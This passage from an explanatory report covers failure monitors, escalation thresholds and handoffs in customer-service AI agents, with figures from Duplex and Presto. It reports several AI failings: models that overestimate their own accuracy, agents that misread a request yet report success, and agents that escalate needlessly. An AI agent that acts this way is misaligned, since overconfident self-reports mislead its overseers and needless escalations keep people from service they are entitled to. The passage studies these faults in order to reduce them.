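At α = 0.9, waiting for another fifth of T adds a penalty of 0.02, which is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a wrong verdict by more than about 2 percentage points. At α = 0.5, the same delay adds 0.1 and has to lower that chance by 20 points to be worthwhile. Higher values of α therefore lead to later alarms, as they did very consistently in the tests.

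The policy first learned to imitate a simple threshold on the failure probability, then improved by trial and error on recorded conversations with many values of α. An operator can therefore change α after training without retraining the policy. Two earlier methods that the researchers tested need a new model or a new fit for each setting.

Unlike the cost ratio h/f, the dial α treats missed failures and false alarms as equally bad, and it penalizes waiting even in conversations that are going well. If half of all conversations fail and α is 0.5, alerting on every one at the first turn gives an average penalty of about 0.25. Waiting until T gives a penalty of 0.5 even if the verdict is then always right. When α is low, the policy can therefore minimize its average penalty by sending nearly everyone to a person. An operator has to choose α by checking what the alarms do in practice.

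### Results on five kinds of conversation

Two of the five datasets come from customer service, and a third contains attempts to persuade people to give to charity. The other two contain runs by language-model agents. AppWorld agents operate simulated apps, for instance to send money to a friend, and ALFWorld agents carry out household tasks in a text-based world.

To see where failures become visible, the researchers had the three large models rate every turn in 100 failed conversations from each dataset for its relevance to the failure, on a scale from 1 to 5. In the table, a turn counts as highly relevant if its average rating was at least 4.

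| Dataset | Share that failed | Median length in turns | Turns highly relevant to the failure | Average position of the first such turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer support | 49.8% | 53 | 4.7% | 73% of the way through |
| Appointment booking by phone | 33.3% | 23 | 5.4% | 84% |
| Persuasion to donate | 46.4% | 21 | 9.0% | 59% |
| AppWorld agents | 59.8% | 26 | 11.3% | 63% |
| ALFWorld agents | 32.6% | 44 | 9.5% | 69% |

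In a customer-support chat of median length, these averages correspond to two or three informative turns, the first around turn 39. That would leave about 14 turns to rescue the conversation.

The next table shows each method's best accuracy at any setting, regardless of how late its alarms came. The two middle columns use the same threshold rule, so any difference between them comes from the predictors.

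| Dataset | Always guess the commoner outcome | Simple predictor | Combined predictor | Combined predictor with α-STOP | Large language model at every turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer support | 50.2% | 69.5% | 81.3% | 87.4% | 87.2% |
| Appointment booking | 66.7% | 68.9% | 79.7% | 80.8% | 72.7% |
| Persuasion | 53.6% | 64.7% | 67.6% | 77.5% | 71.6% |
| AppWorld | 59.8% | 74.8% | 76.8% | 78.8% | 78.5% |
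| ALFWorld | 67.4% | 92.5% | 94.6% | 94.3% | 96.6% |

Learning which turns mattered helped most in the two customer-service datasets, where it added 11 or 12 points. In the persuasion dataset the gain was three conversations out of 102, which could easily be chance. Persuasion is also an odd test of failure, because the alarm predicts that somebody will decline to donate, and a supervisor acting for that person might see nothing to fix.

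The appointment calls allow a loose comparison with AT&T. *Detect, Explain, Escalate* (2025) explains that these calls count as failures if the user hung up late or asked for a person, much like two of AT&T's three kinds of failure. A third of the calls failed in each dataset. AT&T's rules reached 80.3% accuracy after two exchanges, and the 2026 monitor reached 80.8% with no limit on time. The newer system was better at finding failures, with an F-measure of 0.71 compared with about 0.61 for AT&T's rules. The conversations differed too much for this comparison to measure progress, but the modest gap suggests that much of what decides a call's outcome is hard for any model to detect from the record.

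Best accuracy does not account for delay, so Baidya and colleagues also computed a score called hypervolume, which is higher for methods that are accurate early. A method with a single setting that gave 80% accuracy and raised alarms 40% of the way through on average would score 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. With several settings, the score is the total area they cover. The full system had the highest score on all five datasets. In customer support it scored 0.734, compared with 0.710 for the best language model. That lead is real but smaller than readers might assume from the ranking alone. Alerting on every chat at the first turn would already score about 0.49.

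### What the small monitor saves

The small monitor was much cheaper and faster than a large language model. In customer support, GPT-5.2 cost about 2 cents and took 3.6 seconds per decision, while the small monitor cost less than a thousandth of a cent and took 0.03 seconds. Over a 53-turn chat, GPT-5.2 would cost about $1.10 and the small monitor $0.0004. Baidya and colleagues report that, across the five datasets, the small monitor cut cost by a factor of 1,103 to 3,749 and delay by a factor of 31 to 106.

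The cost figures assume that a company pays for its graphics processor only for the milliseconds when the monitor uses it. If the company instead rented the processor around the clock at the paper's price, it would pay about $19 a day. The language model would then cost nearly 60 times as much as the small monitor for a desk with 1,000 chats a day, but only about three times as much for a desk with 50. The language model's cost also includes rereading its ten example conversations at every turn at full price, although suppliers often charge less for repeated text. The figures leave out the cost of training the small monitor and collecting its labels.

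The difference in delay matters most if the system has to wait for the monitor's verdict before it replies. *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* (2026) uses half a second as the limit for a fluent conversation, and the small monitor responds well within that limit. A monitor that runs alongside a typed chat can take three or four seconds without anybody noticing.

The saving came with little or no loss of accuracy. The full system matched the best language model in customer support and on AppWorld, beat it on appointment calls, and was about two points behind on ALFWorld. In customer support it needed the stopping policy to match the language model; with a simple threshold, it was six points worse. The paper compares accuracy with whichever of the three language models did best overall on each dataset, but always compares cost with GPT-5.2. In customer support, the 87.2% was Gemini 3 Pro's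 accuracy, while GPT-5.2 reached 82.4%.

### A support desk with 1,000 chats

Suppose a support desk handles 1,000 chats and 49.8% of them fail, as in the dataset. A predictor with 81.3% accuracy misclassifies 187. The paper doesn't include the number of missed failures, so the table uses an even split between missed failures and false alarms, which fits the paper's other figures. In every row, people see about 498 chats.

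| Predictor | Accuracy | Failures caught | False alarms | Missed failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chats chosen at random | 50% | 248 | 250 | 250 |
| Simple predictor | 69.5% | 345 | 152 | 153 |
| Combined predictor | 81.3% | 404 | 93 | 94 |
| Combined predictor with α-STOP | 87.4% | 435 | 63 | 63 |

A predictor that learns which turns matter lets the desk catch 59 more failures with the same number of interventions. But people still have to handle half the chats, because half of them fail. Even with a perfect predictor, they would have to step in on 498 chats to catch every failure.

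If only 100 of the desk's 1,000 chats failed, and the combined predictor caught failures and raised false alarms at the same rates as before, it would find 81 failures and raise 167 false alarms. Two in three alarms would be wrong, and the predictor would be less accurate than assuming that every chat succeeds, which would be right 90% of the time. It could still be worth using. If an agent's time costs 4 per alarm and a missed failure costs 40, as in the earlier illustration, the predictor would reduce the total cost from 4,000 to about 1,750.

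The agents in the customer-support dataset appear to have been people. In the printed example, the agent gives their name and apologises for the long wait, and the paper refers to some of its data as human dialogues. An alarm in such a chat would call a supervisor to help a member of staff. The paper does not test whether the alarm would work equally well on a chatbot's failures.

### The price of waiting

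The table doesn't show when the alarms arrive. The researchers also tested a version that used only the evidence from individual turns, without the simple predictor's early estimate. It was more accurate than the combined predictor on all five datasets, and its 89.0% in customer support was the highest accuracy of any method in the paper. But it raised alarms so late that its hypervolume fell from 0.698 to 0.574.

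A predictor with 89.0% accuracy would catch about 443 of the support desk's failures, compared with 345 for the simple predictor, but its alarms would come later. People would rescue more chats with it only if a late takeover works more than about 78% as often as an early one (345/443). If they can rescue half of the chats flagged early but only a quarter of those flagged late, they would save about 172 with the simple predictor and 111 with the more accurate one. A field experiment at the shopping site Taobao provides some evidence on whether people can still rescue a conversation that late.

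AT&T faced the same choice between early and accurate alarms on a smaller scale. Just over half of its alarms were right after one exchange and four in five after two, but by then nearly a quarter of the calls were over. No setting of a threshold or of α removes this conflict, because the evidence of failure can appear late in a conversation. If it appears three-quarters of the way through, an alarm at the halfway point is largely a guess based on what usually happens.

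Developers can avoid part of the conflict by using evidence that is not in the visible conversation. In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) predicted from the first round of interaction whether language-model agents would fail, much earlier than monitors of visible behaviour could. They read the model's internal activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while producing its output. They saved computing power by stopping runs they predicted would fail, and could set what share of the runs that would succeed should be allowed to continue. The method requires access to the model's internals, which many companies that rent a model do not have. It also cannot help with customer-support chats between people.

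### Labels that still depend on people

The 2026 monitor needs no turn-by-turn labels, but for customer support it was trained on 19,302 chats marked as resolved or unresolved. Baidya and colleagues argue that companies often record such outcomes anyway. A new product or agent may require fresh outcomes, and the researchers recommend asking a large language model instead until these accumulate. They did not test the monitor on agents absent from its training data.

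Acting on the alarms also makes the labels for retraining the predictor less reliable. When a person takes over a flagged conversation and resolves it, nobody learns whether the system would have failed without help. If the company follows AT&T's practice and records every takeover as a failure, every alarm that leads to a takeover will appear correct. A predictor retrained on those records will learn to repeat its false alarms. To avoid this, the company could let the system continue with a few randomly chosen flagged conversations, but some of those customers would then have a bad experience that the company could have prevented.

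The finding that evidence comes late rests on language models' ratings. The models' input included the whole conversation and the fact that it had failed, so they may have rated a turn as significant that would have looked harmless at the time. One of the researchers rated 50 of the conversations without seeing the models' scores. In the customer support chats, the researcher marked 7.3% of turns as highly relevant, compared with the models' 4.5%, and placed the first such turn 86% of the way through the conversation, compared with 83% for the models. The broad pattern holds, but the 4.7% figure is imprecise. It was not used to train the monitor.

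A turn that looks important may not be the one that made the conversation fail. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, tested this for programming agents. They restarted failed runs from intermediate steps to estimate the chance of success from each, then compared these estimates with the steps that four language-model judges had marked as the first mistake. In 66% of cases, the chance of success did not fall at the marked step. Only 7 of 188 answers named the decisive step. Rating relevance is a different task from naming the first mistake, and code repair differs from conversation, so the result does not refute the ratings. But if turn 10 makes a chat fail and the problem becomes visible only at turn 39, a supervisor who steps in then may be too late.

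This also complicates another way of training early alarms. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) labels a failed run as sound until the first critical error that the agent does not correct, so the monitor does not learn to treat a harmless opening as a failure. However, a person or a program has to find that error, which Shen and colleagues' judges seldom did. *PrefixGuard* (2026) uses only final outcomes as labels, as Baidya and colleagues do, and also tries to show the operator which actions to inspect after an alarm.

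### From an alarm to a rescue

Neither the AT&T paper nor the 2026 paper measured whether acting on an alarm made conversations more successful. Walker and colleagues planned to build their rules into the telephone line and test the effect. Baidya and colleagues acknowledge that a better alarm does not guarantee more successes or lower costs, since both also depend on what happens after the alarm.

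An intervention can do harm. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) studied a language model that watches an agent and interrupts when it expects a failure. Let p be the failure rate without interruptions, r the rate at which interruptions turn failures into successes, and d the rate at which they turn successes into failures. The success rate changes by p × r − (1 − p) × d, so interrupting helps only if

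p > d/(r + d).

If interruptions rescue 30% of failures and spoil 20% of successes, they raise the success rate only when the failure rate is above 40%. They would raise it by about 5 percentage points in the customer-support dataset, where the failure rate is 49.8%, but lower it by 15 points if the failure rate were 10%.

A better predictor reduces d by interrupting fewer of the runs that are going well, but it does not make the interruptions more effective. In that study, even perfect prediction of failure would have raised the success rate by only 4 to 8 points, because agents often failed to recover after a mid-task correction. A person who takes over may do better than an automatic correction, but only if they can work out what has gone wrong from a conversation they have just joined.

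## Systems that decide for themselves when to call a person

Developers can let the system that is talking to the customer decide when to call a person, instead of having a separate failure monitor check the conversation. That system already has its search results, the company's rules and any reasoning it has written out, so asking it whether it needs help takes little extra computation. But a system that has misunderstood a request may not detect the error in its answer.

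### A teacher for the first 1,500 turns

A new system cannot yet judge its own performance. A policy that learns from live customers starts out poor, and if customers give up on it, it never gets the conversations it needs to improve. To help a system through this stage, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *On-line Dialogue Policy Learning with Companion Teaching*, added a human teacher who follows the conversation and can step in at any turn.

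The teacher can grade the system's action, which changes the system's reward, but by then the customer has received any bad reply. Alternatively, the teacher can supply an example action, which the customer receives instead of the system's. The policy then learns from the result as if it had tried that action itself. This protects customers but takes more of the teacher's time.

To make better use of that time, the researchers trained a small model on the example actions to predict what the teacher would do. When the teacher is absent, this model scores the policy's actions. The policy gains δ × p if its action matches the prediction and loses δ × p if it doesn't, where p is the probability the model assigns to its prediction and δ is the largest bonus allowed. Suppose the model predicts with 80% probability that the teacher would ask about price, and the policy asks about the area instead.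 With δ = 1, as in the experiment, the policy loses 0.8 points, slightly less than the one point it loses for every turn. A successful conversation earned 30 points, so the outcome counted for much more than agreement with the teacher.

The teacher could help for only 1,500 turns and used them all at the start of training. Conversations were limited to 20 turns, so the teacher's help covered at least 75 of the roughly 6,000 training conversations. With example actions and predicted grades, the average success rate during training stayed above 70%. In a test after 500 conversations, the policy succeeded nearly 70% of the time, which Chen and colleagues describe as 22.4% higher than without a teacher and about 10% higher than with example actions alone.

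In the experiment, a policy with a 78% success rate played the teacher and another program played the customers, so no person took part. Human teachers are slower and less consistent, which would make their actions harder to predict. The teacher was also present for the early turns whether or not the policy it was teaching needed help. Chen and colleagues concede that this may be uneconomic, and leave open when a person should teach.

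### A classifier that chooses between answering and handing over

In *Learning End-to-End Goal-Oriented Dialog with Maximal User Task Success and Minimal Human Agent Use*, Rajendran, Ganhotra and Polymenakos (2019) had the system also learn when to call a person. They were concerned with customers who behave in ways that the training conversations did not include. A system trained only on recorded conversations will still reply to such customers, often wrongly.

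In this system, a neural network chooses a reply, and a classifier reads that network's internal summary of the conversation and decides whether to send the reply or hand over to a human agent. The classifier learns from rewards. When the agent answers, the answer becomes a training example for the neural network, so that the system can handle similar requests itself later.

The rewards determine how cautious the classifier becomes. Let a be the reward for a correct reply by the system, b the reward for a handoff and c the reward for a wrong reply. If the system's reply has a probability p of being correct, sending it is the better choice when p × a + (1 − p) × c is greater than b, that is, when

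p > (b − c)/(a − c).

If, for example, a = 1, b = 0 and c = −3, the threshold is 75%. A handoff is then one point worse than a correct reply, and a wrong reply is four points worse than a correct one, so the rule 1 − h/f gives the same threshold with h = 1 and f = 4. The classifier learns by trial and error which conversations to hand over, without having to calculate p.

Rajendran and colleagues tested the system on a modified version of the bAbI dialogue tasks, which are artificial conversations about restaurant bookings. In the modified version, simulated users behaved in new ways at test time. *Learning End-to-End Goal-Oriented Dialog* (2016) describes the original tasks. In the longest task, the system gives an average of 18 replies per conversation and picks each from thousands of candidates. Networks did encouragingly well on individual replies but poorly on whole conversations. If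 a system gets each reply right 96% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all 18 right in only 48% of conversations. Handing a few difficult turns to a person can therefore prevent many conversations from failing.

Rajendran and colleagues report that the method met its three aims: raising task success, calling the human only when necessary, and reducing the human's work further by learning from the replies. But the human agent was simulated too, using the correct replies recorded in the data, so it was always right and immediately available, unlike an employee who joins a conversation halfway through.

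The recorded replies also made the rewards easy to compute. A live service would need ratings or reviews of the replies the system sends without consulting a person. Without them, the system's confident mistakes would go uncorrected, much like those of the Cambridge restaurant guide.

Another limitation is that the classifier's only information about a conversation comes from the network whose reply it evaluates. If that network represents an unfamiliar request in the same way as a familiar one, the classifier receives the same numbers for both and cannot distinguish them.

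### An estimate of accuracy and a willingness to act

General language models can make the same choice without a special classifier, because developers can ask them whether to act or escalate. The answer depends on how likely the model is to be right and how much risk it accepts, and a single handoff rate doesn't show how much each factor contributes. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tried to separate the two in *Act or Escalate?* (April 2026).

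The researchers used five sets of recorded human decisions. In four of them, the models predicted whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would call a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would rate higher. The fifth set contained decisions about whom a self-driving car should save in an unavoidable crash. The models escalated between 68% and 100% of these dilemmas, which the researchers analysed separately.

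In each test, the model made a prediction, then saw that prediction and chose whether to implement it or escalate. In most tests it also received a hint with a stated accuracy, for example that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. The researchers varied the stated accuracy to find the level at which each model escalated half the time, which they call the model's implicit threshold.

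The table also shows how many times worse than a handoff an error would have to be for each threshold to be right. This ratio follows from the rule 1 − h/f.

| Model | Accuracy at which it escalates half the time | Cost ratio f/h that would justify this |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
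| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B | Above 100% | None |

At a stated accuracy of 80%, GPT-5-mini would usually act and GPT-5-nano would usually escalate, although both belong to the same model family. Size did not explain the differences, since the larger Qwen model was more cautious than the smaller one, while the larger GPT-5 model was less cautious. The thresholds are rough because the researchers fitted a straight line to curves that sometimes rose and fell. A threshold above 100% means that the line never fell to 50%. None of these thresholds is wrong, since the models had received no information about costs. But a company that replaces one model with another could greatly change its staff's workload without meaning to.

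DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also removed the hint about accuracy to estimate the accuracy implied by each model's behavior. If a model escalated 30% of cases without a hint, and had also escalated 30% when the stated accuracy was 85%, they inferred that it behaved as if its own accuracy were 85%. By this measure, the models' average self-estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while their actual accuracy was between 75% and 80%. A cautious model could still be overconfident, as with Mixtral 8x7B, which had one of the highest thresholds and the highest self-estimate.

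GPT-5-mini's self-estimate was close to its accuracy on average (80% versus 78%), but it underestimated itself by as much as 38 percentage points on loans and overestimated itself by as much as 27 on toxic comments. A support desk using such a model would receive too many of the cases where the model underestimates itself and too few of those where it overestimates itself.

The method assumes that a model without a hint escalates only because its estimate of its own accuracy is low. It might also escalate because it treats loan decisions as a matter for people. The method infers self-estimates from behaviour, and a model asked to state a percentage might give a different one.

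### Teaching a model the cost of an error

Next, the researchers tried to change the models' behaviour by telling them that a wrong decision was four times as bad as an escalation. At that ratio, a model should escalate when its chance of being right is below 75%. The researchers counted how often each model made the better choice by this rule. All these tests included the hint.

| Instructions | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
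|---|---|---|
| Hint only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Hint and cost | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| Hint and longer reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Hint, cost and longer reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Stating the cost was enough to help GPT-5-mini, but it helped Qwen only when Qwen also reasoned at length. The results with longer reasoning come from only 50 cases per condition, compared with 250 in the other tests, so small differences in them are weak evidence.

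Fine-tuning worked better. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B on written calculations of the error rate (100% minus the accuracy given in the hint) multiplied by the cost ratio. For example, with an accuracy of 80% and a cost ratio of four, the result is 4 × 20% = 0.8, which is below the escalation cost of 1, so the model should act. The trained model chose correctly in nearly 100% of cases, including film choices, which were not in its training data.

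The model learned to apply a stated accuracy correctly, but when the researchers removed the hint, it made up an accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%, and used that in its calculation. Its share of correct choices fell to about 84% across all cost ratios, and to between 48% and 68% when an error cost four times as much as an escalation. At that ratio the threshold for acting was 75%, so slightly overestimating the accuracy was enough to make the model act when it should have escalated.

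A support agent seldom has a reliable estimate of its chance of being right. A developer could supply one, using past results on similar requests or a separate success predictor, and let the agent weigh it against the cost. That seems the most practical use of the finding, though nobody tested it here.

### What carries over to conversations

These cases were decisions rather than conversations. Each had two possible answers, one point at which the system could escalate, and a fixed penalty for an error. Whatever the humans had recorded counted as correct, so escalating always gave the correct answer. In a conversation, the agent can first ask the customer a question, and a handoff in the tenth turn is worth less than one in the second.

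If an agent escalates needlessly in 2% of turns and the errors are independent, about 30% of 18-turn conversations will include at least one needless escalation. A threshold that suits a single loan decision would therefore be much too cautious if the agent applied it after every message.

In customer service too, a low handoff rate may mean that an agent is good at its job, that it overestimates its ability, or that it accepts too much risk, so a company has to test for each. The large differences between related models are a good reason to repeat the tests whenever the model changes. The percentages in the tables should not be taken as forecasts for customer service.

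### How reliable current agents are

Agents still fail often and inconsistently on difficult service tasks, which makes the decision to hand off to a person more important. *τ-Bench* introduced a measure of consistency called pass^k, the probability that an agent completes the same task in all of k separate attempts. If an agent's chance of completing a task on a single attempt is p, its pass^k for that task is p to the power k, and the benchmark averages this over its tasks.

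*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) added 97 banking tasks to the benchmark. The agent must find its instructions in 698 documents while it talks to a simulated customer. An average task requires about 19 of those documents and between nine and ten operations on the bank's records. In one task, a customer who has lost a wallet asks the agent to freeze a card, but the bank's rules require cancelling it. Even when the agent received all the necessary documents at the start, the best model completed only 39.7% of tasks.

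Sierra, which developed the benchmark, sells customer-service agents. Its *τ-knowledge* (2026) reports the results from the test's release in March and those of a later leader. The last two columns are calculated from these figures.

| Model | One attempt | All four attempts | All four, if every task were equally hard | Chance that a success is followed by three more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25.5% | 9.3% | 0.4% | 36% |
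| GPT-5.5 | 37.4% | 20.6% | 2.0% | 55% |

GPT-5.5 succeeded on all four attempts at a task ten times as often as it would have if its failures had been spread evenly across tasks. It must therefore handle some tasks fairly reliably and fail others nearly every time. To plan handoffs, a company could test each kind of request many times in advance and send the kinds the agent often fails straight to people, without asking the agent how confident it is. Real customers vary more than a fixed set of tasks, so such tests would still miss some failures.

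Newer models score higher. In the *τ-Banking Benchmark* from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests of AI models, Qwen3.8 Max leads with 51.3%, just ahead of Grok 4.6 with 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 with 50.5%. These scores do not measure repeated success on the same task. With a 51.3% average, the probability of four successes in a row on a task could be anywhere from 7%, if all tasks were equally hard, to 51%, if the model always passed the same ones.

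Voice agents have similar trouble. In Bhosale, Rajgarhia and colleagues' *DuplexWorld* (2026), the best of five commercial systems completed 49% of tasks in a single attempt. In the paper's five business settings, including banking and healthcare, the agent was not allowed to transfer callers, so it could not hand over calls it was unable to handle.

Some low scores reflect faults in the tests. Princeton's *Benchmark* page lists problems, such as wrong answer keys and contradictory policies, in 24 of the 50 original τ-bench airline tasks. Sierra has since made corrections in *τ³-Bench*.

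### How benchmarks count a transfer

A benchmark also needs a rule for scoring handoffs. If an agent transfers a customer whose task is solvable, the usual check of the final database records a failure, just as it would for a wrong booking. This makes h equal to f, so the threshold 1 − h/f falls to zero. To maximize its score, an agent should then attempt every solvable task, however unlikely it is to succeed.

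*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) gives a small example from τ²-bench, an extension of τ-bench with telephone-support tasks. GPT-5-mini failed 11 times in one trial. In one failure, the agent transferred the customer to a person too early instead of looking for the fault. In four others, it never tried the right fix. Those four customers might have been better off with a person, but the agent would probably have earned no credit for transferring them.

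In *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills*, Laskar, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on 500 scenarios built from procedures found in about 350,000 real transcripts. The researchers work for Dialpad, which sells customer-service software. An agent could pass by transferring the customer to a person when that was appropriate, but it also had to follow the procedure and not claim to have done something it had not. GPT-5.4 did best, with an average pass rate of 45.0%.

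The five language models that acted as judges varied widely around that average. The strictest passed 33.8% of GPT-5.4's conversations and the most lenient 58.6%. Simple rules that checked whether the agent had used the required tools and ended the conversation passed 90.6%, but they could not check whether a transfer was appropriate. Because an appropriate transfer counts the same as a solution, the 45% does not show how much work GPT-5.4 would leave for people.

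Reasonable people can disagree about when a transfer to a person is appropriate. *XYEval* (2026) describes a customer who demands compensation for flights that landed as planned. The agent correctly refuses, but makes the transfer when the customer insists on a supervisor. *XYEval* treats this as giving in to pressure, because no one can grant the compensation. Many companies would still want an angry customer to be able to reach a person.

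Instructions can also change how readily an agent hands over to a person. For *MM-tau-p²*, Purwar and Choudhary (2026) wrote prompts that discourage early escalation and tell the agent to try further reasonable steps first. According to their automatic judges, the agents asked for clarification when they already had enough information, yet often failed to ask for confirmation when they should have.

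Simulated customers add another source of error. *τ²-Bench* (2025) found eight mistakes by the simulated customers in the telephone-support tasks it examined. In all eight, the customer agreed to a transfer and ended the conversation before the agent could make it. *EVA-Bench* (2026) gives its simulated callers stricter rules. Some must refuse a transfer and let the agent try something else, as real callers sometimes do. Those who accept must stay on the line until the agent says it is connecting them.

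### Self-assessment or an outside monitor

An agent that decides for itself when to call a person doesn't need a second program or a store of conversations labelled with their outcomes. It can also use facts that a transcript may not contain, such as a failed database search or a conflict between two company rules. It can ask for help before it acts, while a monitor that reads finished messages may not alert anyone until the agent has sent the wrong form.

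But the agent's answer and its confidence come from the same reading of the request. An agent that misreads a request, as AT&T's call router did with the question about a bill, can carry out the wrong task perfectly and report success. The programming agents that Kaddour and colleagues tested reported similar confidence in their successes and failures.

An agent may also fail to detect that a rule applies. *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 120 tasks in regulated services such as banking and insurance. The agents reached the right outcome in 69.3% of 840 runs, but they both reached it and followed the required process in only 13.8%. In one example, an agent files a payment dispute correctly but does not tell the customer that the bank needs written confirmation. An agent that checked only whether it had filed the dispute would have no reason to call a person.

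An outside monitor is more useful the less its mistakes overlap with the agent's own. Suppose an agent's self-assessment and a separate monitor each catch 60 of 100 failures. If their misses are independent, together they miss about 16. If both miss the same 40, the monitor adds nothing. A second copy of the agent's language model, reading the same transcript, will probably miss most of the same failures. A monitor trained on real outcomes, or one that measures signals such as silences and repeated questions, has a better chance of catching failures the agent missed. The agent and monitor can also share information, as AT&T's router and failure predictor did.

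For some requests, the company can write down when a person must take over, so no estimate is needed. Sierra reports that when customers became frustrated, GPT-5.5 searched the bank's documents for the right escalation procedure, while weaker models carried on with their original plan. *Helping Customers in Distress* reports that more than 90% of its agent's handoffs were correct and that the agent made more than 90% of the handoffs it should have. These figures come from the developers' own tests of an agent that mainly questions customers and routes them to the right place. The decision is harder for an agent that tries to solve the problem itself, because it must also recognise when its solution has failed.

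## Google Duplex and Presto Voice: how automation rates were counted

Google built self-assessment into Duplex, a program that phones restaurants and hair salons to make bookings for its users. Presto sold fast-food chains a voice system that took drive-through orders. Both companies published figures for how often their systems worked without human help, and those figures depended heavily on what each company chose to count.

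### A caller that could signal for an operator

Leviathan and Matias (2018) announced the system in *Google Duplex* and explained that it worked only on a few narrow tasks. Even a restaurant booking can be hard to follow, because "OK for 4" may mean four o'clock or four people. When Duplex recognised that it could not complete a task, such as scheduling an unusually complicated appointment, it signalled a human operator, who took over. Leviathan and Matias wrote that Duplex completed most of its tasks without human involvement, but they gave no percentage.

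Duplex needed more supervision while it learned a new kind of call. Experienced operators listened live and could change its behaviour during the conversation, much like the teacher in the experiment by Chen and colleagues. This supervision stopped once Duplex reached the quality Google wanted. After that, the main safeguard during a call was Duplex's ability to detect when it could not handle the call itself.

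Google began with a small test of Duplex in 2018, with users and businesses that had agreed to take part. Scientific American's *How the Testing of Google Duplex Is Coming Along* reported that operators took over one call in five. Ubergizmo reported that Duplex would get the task done in four calls out of five, which appears to be the same figure interpreted differently. The share of calls completed without an operator is not a success rate, because an operator who takes over may still book the table, and Duplex may finish a call alone without booking one.

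### The figures Google confirmed in 2019

By May 2019, Duplex was available on many Android phones and iPhones. Google told reporters that a person began about 25% of its calls, and that a person stepped into about 15% of the calls the machine began, according to The New York Times' *Google’s Duplex Uses A.I. to Mimic Humans (Sometimes)* (2019). The share with no operator at any point was therefore

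0.75 × 0.85 = 0.64, or about 64%.

Some outlets, including Futurism and Digital Trends (in *Google Duplex sounds a lot like a human*), took the 15% as a share of all calls, which would mean that 75 − 15 = 60% of calls were fully automated. The Times's wording supports 64%. Google told Android Authority that a bot conducted roughly 75% of calls (*Google Duplex callers are sometimes actually humans*, 2019). That matches the share the machine began, so it probably includes the calls that an operator later joined.

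Google gave several reasons for having a person start a call, such as not knowing whether the restaurant took reservations or suspecting that the user was a spammer. According to Android Authority, its checks included looking for names that sounded like a prank, phone numbers from outside the United States and restaurants inside hotels. Google was therefore predicting before each call whether Duplex could handle it. The 85% success rate at avoiding operators came from calls Google had already judged suitable, and Duplex might have needed help more often with the rest.

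Nick Fox, the executive in charge of Google's assistant, said the company was not aggressively trying to remove people, because that could make the calls worse for restaurants. This is reasonable if the harm from an awkward call far outweighs the expense of an operator's time. The Times suggested that Google might also want calls made by people as training data for later versions.

The reporters also made more than a dozen attempts to book through Duplex. Four succeeded, three of them through human callers. If a person begins 25% of calls and calls are independent, the chance of at least three human callers in four bookings is about 5%. But these calls were not independent. Two of the bookings were at the same Tibetan restaurant, and Google used a person both times, even though the first booking had shown that the restaurant took reservations. The test is too small to contradict Google's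 figures, but it shows how much one group's experience could differ from them.

### How the rate rose to 99%

In October 2020, Google's *Duplex is getting smarter and making life a little easier* reported a much higher rate, with 99% of Duplex's calls now "entirely automated". Google credited advances in speech recognition, speech synthesis and language models.

Duplex was also making simpler calls than before, phoning businesses to check their opening hours and whether they offered takeaway. It had made over 3 million updates to business listings and just over a million bookings since its launch. If bookings made up a quarter of calls, as these totals suggest, operators could have joined at most 4% of booking calls, a large improvement on 36% in 2019. But the totals cover several years and count results rather than calls, and bookings may have been a much smaller share of calls during the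 pandemic. If they were only about 3% of calls and every other call was automated, the overall automation rate would have reached 99% with no improvement in bookings.

A person may also be listening to an automated call. Google tells business owners on an undated help page that its automated calls to check their details are "monitored by a live supervisor". It does not say there how many calls each supervisor monitors or how closely. Google says on another page, *Help protect against fraudulent calls and texts*, that calls about bookings, prices and stock sometimes come from "a manual operator".

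More recently, Google has given users some of the work that operators used to do. With a feature it announced in September 2026, users can follow a live transcript of a call and take over at any time, according to The Indian Express' *Google’s Gemini AI assistant can now call businesses for you*. In November, Google described how it had built Duplex into Tasks in Gemini, a service in which its Gemini assistant carries out errands. Before Gemini calls a restaurant, the user can state which alternatives are acceptable, such as a table half an hour later. If the restaurant asks for something outside that plan, Gemini ends the call and reports back, according to GeekRadar's *Gemini can take a later table* (2026). This happens when a restaurant wants a deposit, for example, because Gemini cannot give a card number over the phone. No operator has to work on that call, but the user still has to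 book the table.

### Presto's human order takers

Presto's figures left out people who did much more of the work. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what companies tell investors, investigated its claims about Presto Voice. *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), the SEC's settlement order, describes how the system worked.

Until September 2022, every Presto Voice unit in commercial use ran on technology from a supplier, Hi Auto. Presto then began installing units with its own technology at other customers' restaurants. In these units, software turned the driver's speech into text and displayed it to a worker abroad, usually in the Philippines or India. The worker entered the order, and the software read a confirmation to the driver. This version could not process any orders without a worker. In June 2023, Presto began testing a more advanced version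 at a few restaurants, where workers still entered about 70% of orders.

Between October 2022 and May 2023, Presto claimed in five filings that Presto Voice eliminated human order taking. It also reported very high rates of "automated order completion" and "non-intervention", terms it used interchangeably. Presto counted an order as automated if the restaurant's staff did not step in, even if a worker abroad had typed the whole order. The table compares these rates with the figures Presto disclosed later.

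| What Presto reported | When | People counted | Restaurants covered |
|---|---|---|---|
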